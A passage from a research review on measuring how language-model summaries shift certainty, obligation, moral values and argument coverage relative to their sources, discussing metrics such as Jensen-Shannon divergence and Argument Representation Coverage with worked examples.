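| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Rewording the surrounding text made every judge more lenient about an identical sentence. In one case, DeepSeek rejected a change from "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" to "We always mistake" when nothing else was changed. It approved the same change when the surrounding text was also reworded, although its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

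The rewrite condition is the closest to checking a summary, because a summary rewords almost everything. The checklist seems to be an easy fix, but the audit can't show how many good rewrites it would also reject, because the only acceptable candidates in the test differed from the original by a heading. A review of 24 rewrites found a second possible change of meaning in 20 of them, so a judge using the checklist may have rejected some passages for that change rather than the planted edit. All four judges are smaller than the leading models.

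Kaliutau cites *Epistemic Erosion* (Nnamdi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models shift certainty when they summarise or rewrite clinical, legal and scientific texts. The paper's subtitle calls this "an error class beyond hallucination". A separate name makes sense because a hallucination usually adds something that is not in the source, while changing "may" to "does" can leave every name, number and topic intact.

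### Obligations in laws and guidelines

Hardly any research measures whether summaries of laws, guidelines or policies preserve the difference between "must", "should" and "may". The closest evidence comes from related tasks.

*Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.2 what to do in 59 short patient cases, each written for a different recommendation in European guidelines on bowel disease. Three experts rated the answers. The content agreed with the guideline in 91.5 percent of cases, but the wording suited the strength of the recommendation and its evidence in only 74.6 percent. For the 15 weak recommendations, the content was right 14 times and the wording 5 times. The model typically wrote "should" or "must" where the guideline was deliberately tentative. When the prompt asked it to consider the strength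 of the recommendation and the evidence, the wording was suitable in 94.9 percent of all cases.

The model in that study was giving advice, not summarising. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, GPT-4 rewrote the guidelines themselves and unintentionally changed a minority of the information, mostly by omitting it. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes a model that turned permission to close a complaint into a duty to close it while translating legal text into formal rules. The error disappeared after the researchers revised the prompt.

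The same word can express different degrees of obligation in different documents. *Flying blind?*, a review of guidelines on chronic diseases, translates the strongest of three levels in German guidelines as "should". In guidelines from NICE, the body that issues them for England, "should" is the middle level, below "must". Anyone measuring obligation in summaries therefore has to take the scale from the source document.

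Counting modal verbs will not work either. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model writing on the same topics. People used "should" more often than models did (6.1 versus 4.6 times per 10,000 words) and "must" less often (2.5 versus 3.4). A summary could show the same pattern just because of the model's style.

Model judges may also rely too much on words of obligation such as "must". In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), GPT-4o found an obligation in 2 percent of a set of everyday sentences, and in 98 percent after the researchers added such words. A judge with this bias would probably detect a "must" missing from a summary, but it could also misclassify "they must be tired" as an obligation.

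### A signed measure of strength

These studies contain most of the parts of a general measure, which could work as follows:

1. List the source's claims and match each to its counterpart in the summary. Count unmatched claims separately, since a missing claim has no strength to compare.
2. Check that each matched pair points in the same direction, and count reversals separately.
3. Rate both versions on an ordered scale. For certainty, the levels could be possible (1), probable (2) and definite (3). For obligation, they could be "may" (1), "should" (2) and "must" (3).
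4. Subtract the source's level from the summary's, so that a positive difference means strengthening and a negative one weakening.
5. Report the share of matched claims that became stronger and the share that became weaker.

The second step is needed because strength and direction are easy to confuse. Du and colleagues put "certainly absent" on the same five-level scale as "probable" and "possible". By their definitions, a summary that turned "no pneumonia" into "pneumonia" would count as removing an uncertainty, even though it reversed the finding.

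The last step keeps opposite changes from cancelling out. Suppose a summary says, "The closure would probably put forty people on the street, so the council must reject the plan." Certainty falls from 3 to 2 and obligation rises from 2 to 3, so the average difference is 0 although both claims changed. In summary E, certainty about the harm falls from 3 to 1, and the call to reject the plan is missing.

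The same thing happens in real data. Claude 2's summaries contained 105 generalised conclusions, close to the 108 in the 200 abstracts, but 23 summaries differed from their abstracts in whether they generalised. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve certainty, increases and decreases became roughly equal, but about 40 percent of the rewrites still changed the level of certainty.

The rating step is the least reliable. Belem and colleagues found that older classifiers, which score each text on its own, gave nearly everything a high certainty score and missed moderate differences. Giving a judge both versions together works better, though it shows only which version is stronger and roughly by how much.

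A judge's mistakes inflate both the share of claims marked as weakened and the share marked as strengthened, as they do with stance labels. If the mistakes are equally common in both directions, the gap between the shares is more trustworthy than their total. The gap also depends on the source, because a definite claim can only become weaker and a very tentative one can only become stronger, so researchers should report results separately for tentative and definite claims.

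## Moral language and human values

A summary can keep the shelter author's stance and its strength but give a different reason for the stance, such as safety in the town centre instead of the welfare of the forty people. Detecting this change requires labels for the values a text appeals to, and most researchers take their labels from one of two psychological theories.

### Moral foundations and basic values

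Moral Foundations Theory sorts moral judgments into five pairs of labels, one for upholding a principle and one for violating it. Lei, Miah and colleagues (2024), in *EMONA*, used the ten labels on news articles, with definitions along these lines:

| Upheld | Violated | What the judgment is about |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | Compassion and sensitivity to suffering |
| Fairness | Cheating | Justice and equality, as against discrimination or exploitation |
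| Loyalty | Betrayal | Patriotism and sacrifice for one's group |
| Authority | Subversion | Respect for authority and tradition, and the duty of authorities to keep order |
| Purity | Degradation | Sanctity and cleanliness, as against disgusting or degrading acts |

Some researchers add a sixth pair, liberty and oppression.

Schwartz's theory covers goals in general, so it includes success and pleasure as well as moral principles. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, summarise its ten basic values in four groups:

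| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independence), stimulation (novelty), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through competence), power (status and control) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint), tradition (inherited customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to us), universalism (the welfare of everyone and of nature) |

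The values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as universalism and power, tend to conflict. A more detailed version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 values. In these terms, the shelter author appeals to universalism, and the summary about the town centre appeals to security.

### Computing and comparing value profiles

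A value profile shows what share of a text's value labels belongs to each value. To compute it, a person or a model labels every word or sentence that appeals to a value, counts the labels for each value and divides by the total. A text with three harm labels and one cheating label has a profile of 0.75 harm and 0.25 cheating.

The usual way to compare two profiles is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the source's profile, Q the summary's and M the average of the two, then:

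KL(P, M) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, and values with a share of zero add nothing to it. Comparing each profile with the average of the two avoids a division by zero when the summary omits a value. The result is 0 bits for identical profiles and 1 bit for profiles that share no values.

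If the source is split evenly between care and fairness and the summary mentions only care, P is (0.5, 0.5), Q is (1, 0) and M is (0.75, 0.25).

- KL(P, M) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208
- KL(Q, M) = 1 × log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415
- divergence = (0.208 + 0.415) / 2 = 0.31 bits

With natural logarithms the same example gives 0.22, and some software returns the square root of that, 0.46. Figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same version of the measure.

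The divergence also tends to fall as a summary keeps more moral words, even when it keeps them at random. If a summariser randomly keeps two words from an article's five care words and five fairness words, both come from the same foundation in four cases out of nine, and the average divergence is 0.14 bits. If it keeps four, the average falls to 0.04. A summary with no moral words has no profile, because its shares would be zero divided by zero.

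Another weakness is that the measure treats all replacements alike. A summary that replaces universalism entirely with benevolence diverges by 1 bit, and so does one that replaces it with power, a much bigger change. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) defines a distance between values. Values k steps apart on the circle of 19 have a distance of 2k/19, which ranges from 0.11 for neighbours to 0.95 for values on opposite sides. The paper uses this distance to adjust a classifier's output, but it could also serve as a weight when comparing profiles.

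### Asking models to keep moral words

Liscio and colleagues ran the main experiment on moral language in summaries. They used the 400 news articles in *EMONA*, in which human annotators had marked 45,199 events (words for actions or occurrences) and given 9,613 of them one of the ten moral labels. Three language models summarised 60 of the articles in up to 200 words each, with five kinds of prompt:

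- Plain: summarise the article.
- Direct: summarise it and preserve the author's moral framing.
- Chain of thought: first list the morally framed words, then write a summary that keeps as many as possible.
- Human list: the same request, but with the annotators' list of moral words.
- Classifier list: the same, with a list from a small model trained on the annotations of the other articles.

The researchers introduced two measures. The moral count is the number of the article's moral words that also appear in the summary, with words reduced to their dictionary form. The moral divergence is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the ten-label profiles of the article and the summary. They also ran SummaC and QAFactEval to check whether factual consistency declined.

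People then judged the summaries written by Llama-3-70B, which had done best on the general quality metrics. For each of the 60 articles, two crowd workers highlighted the passages they considered morally framed and rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved them. Eight researchers in media and communication rated the summaries of 24 articles on a similar scale, with one researcher assigned to each article.

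| Prompt | Moral words kept | Moral divergence | SummaC | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.85 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Direct | 6.49 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| Chain of thought | 7.31 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Human list | 10.02 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| Classifier list | 8.75 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 3.40 | 3.96 |

The articles had about 19 moral words each, so the plain summaries kept 31 percent of them and the summaries with the human list kept 53 percent. SummaC scores hardly differed between the two, so keeping moral words does little harm to factual consistency, and SummaC would not have detected their loss.

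The count for the human list is weaker evidence than it appears, because the prompt included the words that the measure counts. Those summaries were also longer, averaging 175 words against 153. Keeping more words lowers the divergence by itself, so the fall from 0.26 to 0.17 is not independent evidence that the model kept the right words.

The human ratings are better evidence. The experts significantly preferred all four other prompts to the plain one, but their ratings did not differ significantly among those four. Simply asking the model to preserve the moral framing raised the experts' ratings by 0.63 points, more than half of the total gain of 1.13. The crowd's ratings showed no significant benefit from that instruction and only a small one from the two external lists.

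The paper mentions no correction for testing ten pairs of prompts. With a strict correction (Bonferroni), the p-value for the crowd's preference for the classifier list over the plain prompt would rise from 0.007 to 0.07, narrowly missing significance. The experts' preference would remain significant, at 0.02.

In explaining their ratings, some experts complained that a summary had added moral framing to a neutral passage. One summary called a development "a blow for the Trump campaign", though the article had not. Such complaints made up 23 percent of the comments on chain-of-thought summaries, 17 percent with the human list and 14 percent with the direct prompt, but only 2 to 3 percent with the classifier list or the plain prompt. A model may add moral language when it has to identify the article's moral language itself.

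The moral count cannot detect these additions because it includes only words that the annotators marked in the article. It would also miss a good synonym, such as "denounced" for "condemned".

No automatic score correlated significantly with the crowd ratings. This is a reason not to rely on the moral count, but it doesn't prove the count is useless. The ratings were noisy because each worker chose which passages to rate, and the number of passages ranged from none to 31. When a summary kept a moral word from a highlighted passage, workers rated that passage between 3.5 and 3.8 on average, higher than the overall ratings. However, such a summary is also more likely to have covered the passage at all.

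Summaries made with the human list kept more moral words than those made with the classifier list, but neither the crowd nor the experts rated them higher. Liscio and colleagues suspect that trying to fit in too many moral words leaves too little room for the article's key points.

### Matching profiles, opposite judgments

A summary can match the source's profile of moral words and still reverse its judgment. Suppose the source reads, "Closing the shelter would be fair to taxpayers but too cruel to the people who sleep there." Its moral words are "fair" (fairness) and "cruel" (harm).

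| Summary | Moral words kept | Moral divergence | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the shelter would be cruel to the people who sleep there, but fair to taxpayers. | 2 of 2 | 0 | Fairness now seems to outweigh harm |
| The council calls the closure fair, and campaigners call it cruel. | 2 of 2 | 0 | The author's judgments now belong to other people |
| The closure would be fair to taxpayers and would not be cruel to anyone. | 2 of 2 | 0 | The summary denies the harm |

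The study had no human labels for the summaries, so the zero in the last row is based on the assumption that a retained word keeps the label it had in the article. Someone labeling the word again in the summary might choose care instead of harm. A good consistency check should reject the second and third summaries, because the source does not support them. The source does support both halves of the first, so that summary would pass both a consistency check and a profile comparison while pointing the reader toward closing the shelter.

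Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *SemEval-2023 Task 4*. Someone argues that social media is good because it fosters free speech, even if it makes people less polite. A person who ranked politeness above free speech could use the same facts to argue that social media is bad, and a list of the values mentioned would be the same for both arguments.

The labels in *EMONA* also don't record who is making the judgment. Lei and colleagues told their annotators to label the author's moral judgments and, inside quotations, those of the person quoted. In one article, a group of gay and lesbian Republicans denounces a campaign ad by Texas governor Rick Perry and says "we should support equality". The annotators labelled "equality" as fairness, the same label they would have used if the reporter had made the appeal.

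Quotations made up 9 percent of the text in the 60 test articles but contained 16 percent of the moral words. Summaries written from a list of moral words had about three times as many quotations as the plain ones. Quoting can be a good way to preserve moral language as long as the summary names the right speaker, but the profile does not record whether it does.

Some newer labelling schemes record more. In the shared task described in *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked whether each value was "attained" or "constrained", so a text about making a town safer and one about making it more dangerous get different labels. This would help with the third summary in the table, but the "constrained" label does not record whether the author objects. The dataset in *MOKA* (2023) identifies who acts (the agent) and who is affected (the patient) in each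 moral event.

Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, come closest to recording a whole moral argument. For each German passage that uses a value to support a demand, they label the value, the demand, who makes it, who should act on it, and who would benefit or lose. For the shelter passage, the record would look like this:

- Value: care
- Demand: reject the plan
- Made by: the author
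- Addressed to: the council
- Would benefit: the forty people

Summary D ("The author wants the council to reject the plan because forty people would lose shelter") preserves nearly all of this, but it would score lower on a count of moral words because it omits "indefensible".

Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did poorly at finding the exact words that expressed values, with an F1 of at most 0.22. They did much better at extracting or reconstructing demands, which human raters scored an average of 4.27 out of 5 for accuracy, with no notable difference between explicit and implicit demands. Comparing demands may therefore be more practical than comparing moral words, at least when the source makes a demand.

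### How reliably people and models detect values

Any profile is only as good as its labels, and both people and models find the labelling hard.

| Task | Agreement between people | Prompted models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an event in the news carries a moral judgment | kappa 0.53 | F1 0.60 (GPT-4) | F1 0.64 |
| Finding the moral words in the same dataset | not measured | F1 0.22 to 0.24 | F1 0.47 |
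| Labelling sentences with 19 Schwartz values | alpha 0.37 to 0.70, depending on language | F1 0.25 (GPT-4o) | F1 0.39 |
| Choosing one of ten Schwartz values for a short text | kappa 0.58 | 68% correct | not tested |

Lei and colleagues found that people agreed more on which of the ten moral labels to use (kappa 0.72) than on whether an event had any moral content. Loyalty, betrayal, purity and degradation together make up only 4 percent of their moral labels. At that rate, an article with 19 moral words would have less than one from these four categories on average, so a summary could drop them with little effect on the moral profile.

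Simple word lists are bad at detecting moral appeals because most uses of moral words are not appeals. A list reached an F1 of 0.32 on the task in the first row. Every passage that Becker and colleagues collected contained a word from their dictionary of moral terms. Experts reviewed the test set again for missed cases, and still only 45 percent of its passages used a value to support a demand. For example, "child poverty" can be part of an accusation against a mayor or simply the topic of a research project.

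Models also mistake moral words for moral appeals, though less often. In a sample of 150 passages, they found a moral appeal in 59 percent, while the experts found one in 38 percent on average. The false alarms were typically passages that used words like "duty" or "right" descriptively or inside quotations. Summaries contain a lot of reported language like this, so a detector may attribute moral appeals to a summary that only describes someone else's.

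Detecting Schwartz's values is no easier. In the 2023 shared task, 39 teams tried to identify 20 categories of values in short arguments, and the best system had an F1 of 0.56. The best scores fell to 0.40 on arguments from an Islamic religious text and 0.34 on arguments from *The New York Times*, two sources missing from the training data.

The 2024 task used whole news articles and party manifestos, which are closer to what people summarise. It covered 74,231 sentences in nine languages, and the best F1 was 0.39. The winning system from 2023 scored 0.20 without retraining. According to the task overview, value detectors do not yet work robustly across genres. This is a problem for anyone comparing a long article with a short summary, because the summary is arguably a genre of its own.

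Systems were much better at classifying a value as attained or constrained, with a best F1 of 0.83 compared with 0.52 for random answers. But they classified only values that human annotators had already identified, and in practice a system would have to find the values first.

Newer results are similar. Yeste and Rosso reported an F1 of 0.29 for a small trained model on English versions of the 2024 texts and 0.24 for Qwen2.5-72B, an older language model that was given only definitions of the values. Describing the circle of values in the prompt slightly lowered the score. They also merged "attained" and "constrained" into a single label, so their profiles would not distinguish a safer town from a more dangerous one.

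The 68 percent in the last row of the table comes from Chetvergov and colleagues, who tested 20 models on 1,000 short Russian texts. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, was right on 86 percent. The correct value was among a model's top three choices in 89 percent of cases, so most models could roughly identify what motivated the text. Scores would probably be lower on ordinary writing, because the researchers kept only texts on which two other models had agreed. Leading models would probably do better than the ones tested, but any score has limited meaning because two people chose the same value for only 62 percent of the texts.

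The direction of the errors matters more for summaries than the overall accuracy. The models labelled 29.5 percent of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9 percent of the benevolence texts as universalism. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 percent of the universalism texts as benevolence. It would miss most summaries that turned a demand for equal rights into a plea for kindness, because it would label both texts benevolence.

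Grouping the ten values into the four broad categories reduces the problem, since benevolence and universalism both belong to self-transcendence. With this grouping, the researchers found that each category's share of the models' labels was within about five percentage points of the true share. A profile with four categories would hide some real changes, but its results would be easier to trust. It would still show the change from universalism to security in the summary about the town centre.

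### Differences between languages and cultures

In the 2024 task, annotators marked 30 percent of French sentences and 86 percent of Hebrew ones as referring to a value. Some of this gap may reflect the choice of texts, but a separate team labelled each language, and the teams may have applied different thresholds. If a Hebrew article had a French summary, the two teams' labels could make it look as if the summary had dropped most of the values.

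Models differ in how readily they label a value as present. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people from 14 language communities to write the moral of a story, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash label the morals with Schwartz's ten values. The models agreed on 85 percent of their yes-or-no labels, but GPT-4o assigned no value to 35.9 percent of the human-written morals, compared with 4.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The high agreement is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because two labellers can easily agree that a rare value is absent.

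Both labellers found a value in nearly all the morals that models wrote. These morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than the human ones did, and expressed power, achievement and hedonism less often. Writing a moral is a different task from summarising, but if summaries show the same pattern, they will gradually replace unusual values with familiar ones.

This pattern could also bias the measurement. Usually a person wrote the source and a model wrote the summary, so a detector that finds values more easily in a model's prose could make the summary seem to have kept more than it did. To check, researchers could have the same model paraphrase the source at full length and compare the detector's labels for the two texts. Any difference would come from the model's style or its paraphrasing, not from shortening the text.

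## Measuring which arguments survive

A summary can appeal to the same values as its source and still leave out the author's main reason. Every summary has to omit something, so complaints about omissions are hard to settle. It helps if someone first lists the arguments a summary should keep, because anyone can then count the missing ones.

### Argument roles

Such a list usually records the role of each statement. A claim is a statement that someone could dispute, a reason supports a claim, and the conclusion is the claim that the whole text argues for. In the shelter passage, the conclusion is that the council should reject the plan, and the reason is that the closure would put forty people on the street in January, which the author calls indefensible. The saving of £200,000 is a concession, a point for the other side that the author accepts but considers less important.

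Xu and Ashley, in *Multi-Granularity Argument Mining in Legal Texts*, label three roles specific to court opinions: the issue (the legal question), the conclusion (the court's decision on it) and the reasons for that decision. Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026), in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, give the example of two drivers who claim damages from each other after an accident (the issue). The court finds the plaintiff 90 percent at fault (the conclusion) because the plaintiff should have done more to avoid the accident (the reason). A summary that gave only the percentages would be accurate but would not explain why the court decided that way.

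### Argument Representation Coverage

Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, turned a list of this kind into a score called Argument Representation Coverage. It takes five steps:

1. People mark the source's salient arguments, meaning those a summary ought to include, and give each one a role.
2. GPT-4o splits each argument into atomic facts.
3. An entailment model discards any fact that does not follow from the argument. In one case, a father wanted the mother held in contempt for denying him access, and GPT-4o produced the "fact" that he had applied for denial of access.
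4. A model judge compares each remaining fact with the summary and labels it covered, missing or wrong.
5. Two averages turn the labels into a score.

role coverage = facts covered in the role / all facts in the role

score = sum of the role coverages / number of roles

The paper uses "role" both for a kind of argument and for a single argument of that kind, so the second formula can be read in two ways. If an opinion has six salient reasons and one conclusion, the conclusion counts for half the score on the first reading and a seventh on the second.

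The judge checks whether the summary supports each fact, which is the reverse of a consistency check. This works because the facts are short and the list contains only what a summary should include. Almost every summary would fail if it had to support the whole source.

The shelter passage has one argument in each role, so both readings give the same result. It splits into six facts:

- Saving: the closure would save money; the amount is £200,000 a year.
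- Harm: the closure would put forty people on the street; this would happen in January; it is indefensible.
- Conclusion: the council should reject the plan.

| Summary | Saving | Harm | Conclusion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: would save £2 million | 1/2 | 0/3 | 0/1 | 0.17 |
| B: would save £200,000 | 2/2 | 0/3 | 0/1 | 0.33 |
| C: would save money and affect forty people | 1/2 | 0/3 | 0/1 | 0.17 |
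| D: author wants the plan rejected because forty people would lose shelter | 0/2 | 1/3 | 1/1 | 0.44 |
| E: may have drawbacks | 0/2 | 0/3 | 0/1 | 0 |

Summary B, which gets full marks for consistency, scores (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33. The columns are more informative than the total because they show that B keeps all of the saving and loses all of the objection. The labels also distinguish A, which has one wrong fact, from C, which has none, although both score 0.17.

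### Results on court opinions and scientific papers

Elaraby and Litman's main dataset has 1,049 cases from the Canadian Legal Information Institute, each with a summary written by an expert. The opinions average 4,382 words and the summaries 273. Argument sentences make up 7.66 percent of the opinions but 66.51 percent of the summaries, so a summariser has to find a few important sentences in a long text.

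The second dataset has 40 papers on computer graphics. Its argument roles are the authors' own claims, background claims and data. The salient arguments are those in sentences that annotators rated most relevant to a summary. About 74 percent of the text is argumentative, so the difficulty is choosing among arguments rather than finding them.

Eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters summarised both sets. GPT-4o judged all the papers and a sample of 100 cases, and a smaller DeepSeek model judged all the cases.

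| | 100 cases | All 1,049 cases | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.838 |
| Best model | 0.677 | 0.725 | 0.799 |
| Worst model | 0.451 | 0.539 | 0.668 |

The gap between people and models on the legal cases is less meaningful than it looks. The list of salient arguments there appears to come from the human summaries themselves, which would guarantee those summaries a score close to 1. Their 0.986 confirms that the judge can recognise a covered fact, but not that another lawyer would have chosen the same arguments. On the scientific papers, the list is independent of the human summaries, and the best model comes within 0.04 of them. (The models had some help, because their target length was that of the longest of three human summaries.)

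Most of the lost facts were missing rather than wrong. On the 100 cases, the best model's summaries omitted 35.7 percent of the facts and misreported 2.0 percent. But the boundary between the two labels is unclear. In two of the paper's examples, a summary keeps a point about a method but drops the comparison with an earlier method. GPT-4o labelled one of these facts wrong and the other missing.

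Averaging can also make coverage look better than it is. The best model on the scientific papers scored 0.80, although its summaries left out a third of all the facts. This can happen if the summaries omit the largest share of facts from the arguments or papers that contain the most.

In their follow-up, Elaraby and colleagues tested newer models on all 1,049 cases. GPT-5-mini scored 0.742 and Qwen3-14B 0.738, so omission was still a problem, although neither is a leading model. The researchers then trained smaller models on 1,000 other opinions. Training on summaries written by Qwen3-14B raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.658 to 0.781, and as few as ten examples produced most of the benefit across the models they trained. Training on expert-written summaries instead lowered the same model's score to 0.526. Some models trained on expert summaries wrote fluently about the procedure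 or one side's allegations but left out the court's decision, and one such summary, 265 words long, scored 0.

Asking models to focus on the key arguments did not reliably improve coverage either. When Elaraby and Litman tried this with four models, coverage of the legal cases rose slightly for two and fell for the other two. Coverage of the scientific papers fell for all four.

### Agreement with legal experts

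To test the metric, Elaraby and Litman used 90 summaries of legal opinions that two legal experts had rated from 1 (no arguments covered) to 4 (all covered). The experts' agreement was only moderate, with a weighted kappa (which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones) of 0.46. The researchers removed the three summaries on which the ratings differed by more than one point, which raised kappa to 0.605. They then compared each metric's scores with the experts' average ratings for the other 87.

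| Metric | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|
| Argument Representation Coverage, DeepSeek judge | 0.509 |
| Argument Representation Coverage, GPT-4o judge | 0.465 |
| FActScore | 0.405 |
| ROUGE-1 (counts shared words) | 0.391 |
| Best version of SummaC | 0.387 |

The older metrics had an unusual advantage here, because they too checked the list of salient arguments against the summary. Even so, counting shared words did as well as SummaC. With 87 summaries, a Kendall correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the lead of 0.06 over FActScore could be chance. The DeepSeek judge was the best of eight that the researchers tried, so its score is probably slightly inflated. The new metric's main advantage is that only it identifies what is missing.

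Coverage also doesn't measure how much unimportant material a summary includes. On another sample of 100 legal summaries, two Qwen models covered almost the same share of the salient facts (0.642 and 0.637), but salient facts made up 88 percent of the content of one model's summaries and 63 percent of the other's. Without a length limit, a summariser could raise its coverage just by writing more.

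### Position and role

The models drew mostly on the beginning and end of their input. This is a risk for legal opinions, because the human summaries use material from throughout the text. With GPT-4o as judge, coverage was lower when the salient arguments came later in the opinion. The correlations ranged from -0.14 to -0.37 across models, and not all were significant. They measure whether coverage falls for later arguments, so they could miss a loss concentrated in the middle. Position had no consistent effect in the scientific papers.

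Role mattered as well. In the legal cases, conclusions survived better than issues and reasons. To measure this, Elaraby and Litman defined a bias score for each role:

bias = (1 − role coverage) / log(1 + the role's share of all arguments in the source)

A higher bias score means worse coverage. The denominator is meant to correct for how common each role is, but it makes rare roles look neglected. If two roles both have a coverage of 0.6, but one makes up 10 percent of the arguments and the other 60 percent, the rarer role's bias score is about five times as high. The finding about conclusions also holds for plain coverage, without this correction. In the scientific papers, background claims appeared to have the worst coverage, but the correction explains part of that result.

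A reader of such a summary would typically learn what the court decided but less about its reasons. A stance check would miss this, because the conclusion alone is usually enough to label the summary's stance correctly.

### Key point matching

When the source is a collection of hundreds of short arguments, a list of the facts in each one would be far too long. In *From Arguments to Key Points*, Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020) proposed a short list of key points instead, with a count of the arguments that match each one. For the proposal to ban homeschooling, the most common key point in favour was that mainstream schools are essential for social skills, with 61 matching arguments. The most common key point against was that parents should be free to choose, with 28.

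A professional debater wrote up to seven key points for each side of 28 topics without seeing any arguments. Eight people then compared each argument with the key points for its side, and a match counted if at least 60 percent of them chose it. The key points covered 72.5 percent of the arguments, 4.7 percent clearly matched none, and the remaining 22.8 percent were ambiguous. For example, annotators were split between "homeschools cannot be regulated" and "parents are not qualified as teachers" for the argument that homeschooling lets parents with fringe views push their agenda on their children. The average kappa was 0.5, so matching an argument to a key point is about as subjective as rating a legal summary.

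The counts can serve as weights, which Argument Representation Coverage lacks, but their accuracy depends on the matching. *Overview of the 2021 Key Point Analysis Shared Task* (2021) describes two systems that produced an identical key point. One matched it to 35 percent of the arguments, in line with the human labels, and the other matched it to a much larger share.

Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o-mini to compare a system's generated key points with a reference list. In one prompt, the model counts the reference points that the generated list covers, and in another, it counts the distinct points in the generated list. The model can give half points for partial matches, and the final scores are averages over ten runs.

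Coverage is the share of reference points covered, as in Ri and colleagues' test of metrics. The redundancy score is:

redundancy = 1 − distinct generated points / all generated points

In an example from their instructions to human raters, the reference list has four objections to mandatory vaccination. A system generates five points that cover three of the objections but omit the claim that vaccines are unnecessary for children's health, so coverage is 0.75. Two of the five points concern side effects and another two partly overlap, leaving 3.5 distinct points, so redundancy is 0.30.

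Four people with experience in the field rated 126 generated summaries in the same way. GPT-4o-mini's coverage score had a Pearson correlation with their average rating of up to 0.767 across all topics, and up to 0.803 within a single topic and side. The best older metric, which uses a small matching model, reached 0.541 and 0.698. Metrics based on text similarity reached at most 0.265 and 0.402. GPT-4o-mini's figures come from the best of nine temperature settings, but the worst still gave 0.725 across all topics.

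These correlations are much higher than those for legal opinions, partly because the task is easier. The model judge compares two short lists instead of checking facts against a long summary, and the raters saw the same reference list as it did. The study therefore shows that a model can count matches roughly as people do, but not that the reference list is correct.

Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, found many faults in that list, which comes from a later version of the debater's dataset. Their annotators judged that only 68.3 percent of the arguments assigned to a key point expressed the same reasoning. They considered 52.5 percent of the key points distinct, compared with 95.2 percent for a list written by an ordinary language model. On the one topic where they checked the arguments labelled as matching no key point, two-thirds did match one. Judging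 systems by such a list can penalise a better summary.

Deciding which key points are duplicates takes judgment, though. For mandatory vaccination, an annotator reduced five key points to two, "child vaccination saves lives" and "children should not suffer from preventable diseases". One of the points removed was that vaccination is necessary to protect others. This seems to be a separate and important reason, because it explains why vaccination should be mandatory and not just recommended. A summary with only the two remaining points would score 2/5 = 0.40 on the original list and 1 on the shorter one.

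### What coverage leaves out

The scores in the shelter example depend just as much on what is on the list. Xu and Ashley's legal roles have no obvious place for a concession, so an annotator who followed them might leave out the saving. With only the harm and the conclusion on the list, B's score falls from 0.33 to 0 and D's rises from 0.44 to 0.67. The shorter list separates the two summaries better, but the scores no longer reflect that D leaves out the cost of keeping the shelter open.

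Language models can now draw up the list. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) describes a system that starts from the main conclusion and works backwards to the reasons for it. This would make coverage practical to measure for ordinary articles, but a model that misses an argument when summarising may also miss it when making the list. People should therefore check at least a sample of the lists against the sources.

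Equal weighting is another limitation, as Elaraby and colleagues acknowledge. In the argument about harm to the shelter's users, "this would happen in January" counts as much as "the closure would put forty people on the street". Unequal weights could fix this, but someone would have to choose them, and reasonable people would disagree about the choice.

The most serious problem is that coverage ignores what an argument is used for. Summary G below is the slanted sentence from the first section, and H is a new summary of the same passage:

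- G: Although it would put forty people on the street in January, closing the night shelter would save £200,000 a year.
- H: The council should reject the plan because closing the night shelter would save only £200,000 a year.

G covers both facts about the saving and two of the three about the harm, so it scores (1 + 0.67 + 0) / 3 = 0.56. H covers the saving and the conclusion, so it scores (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Both score higher than D (0.44), even though G is slanted and H turns the author's concession into the reason for rejecting the plan. A strict consistency check should reject H but not G.

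In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had models summarise 200 Swiss criminal court decisions for a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer or no one in particular. Other models listed the facts in each decision, labelled them favourable, unfavourable or neutral to the defence, and checked which ones each summary included.

balance = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

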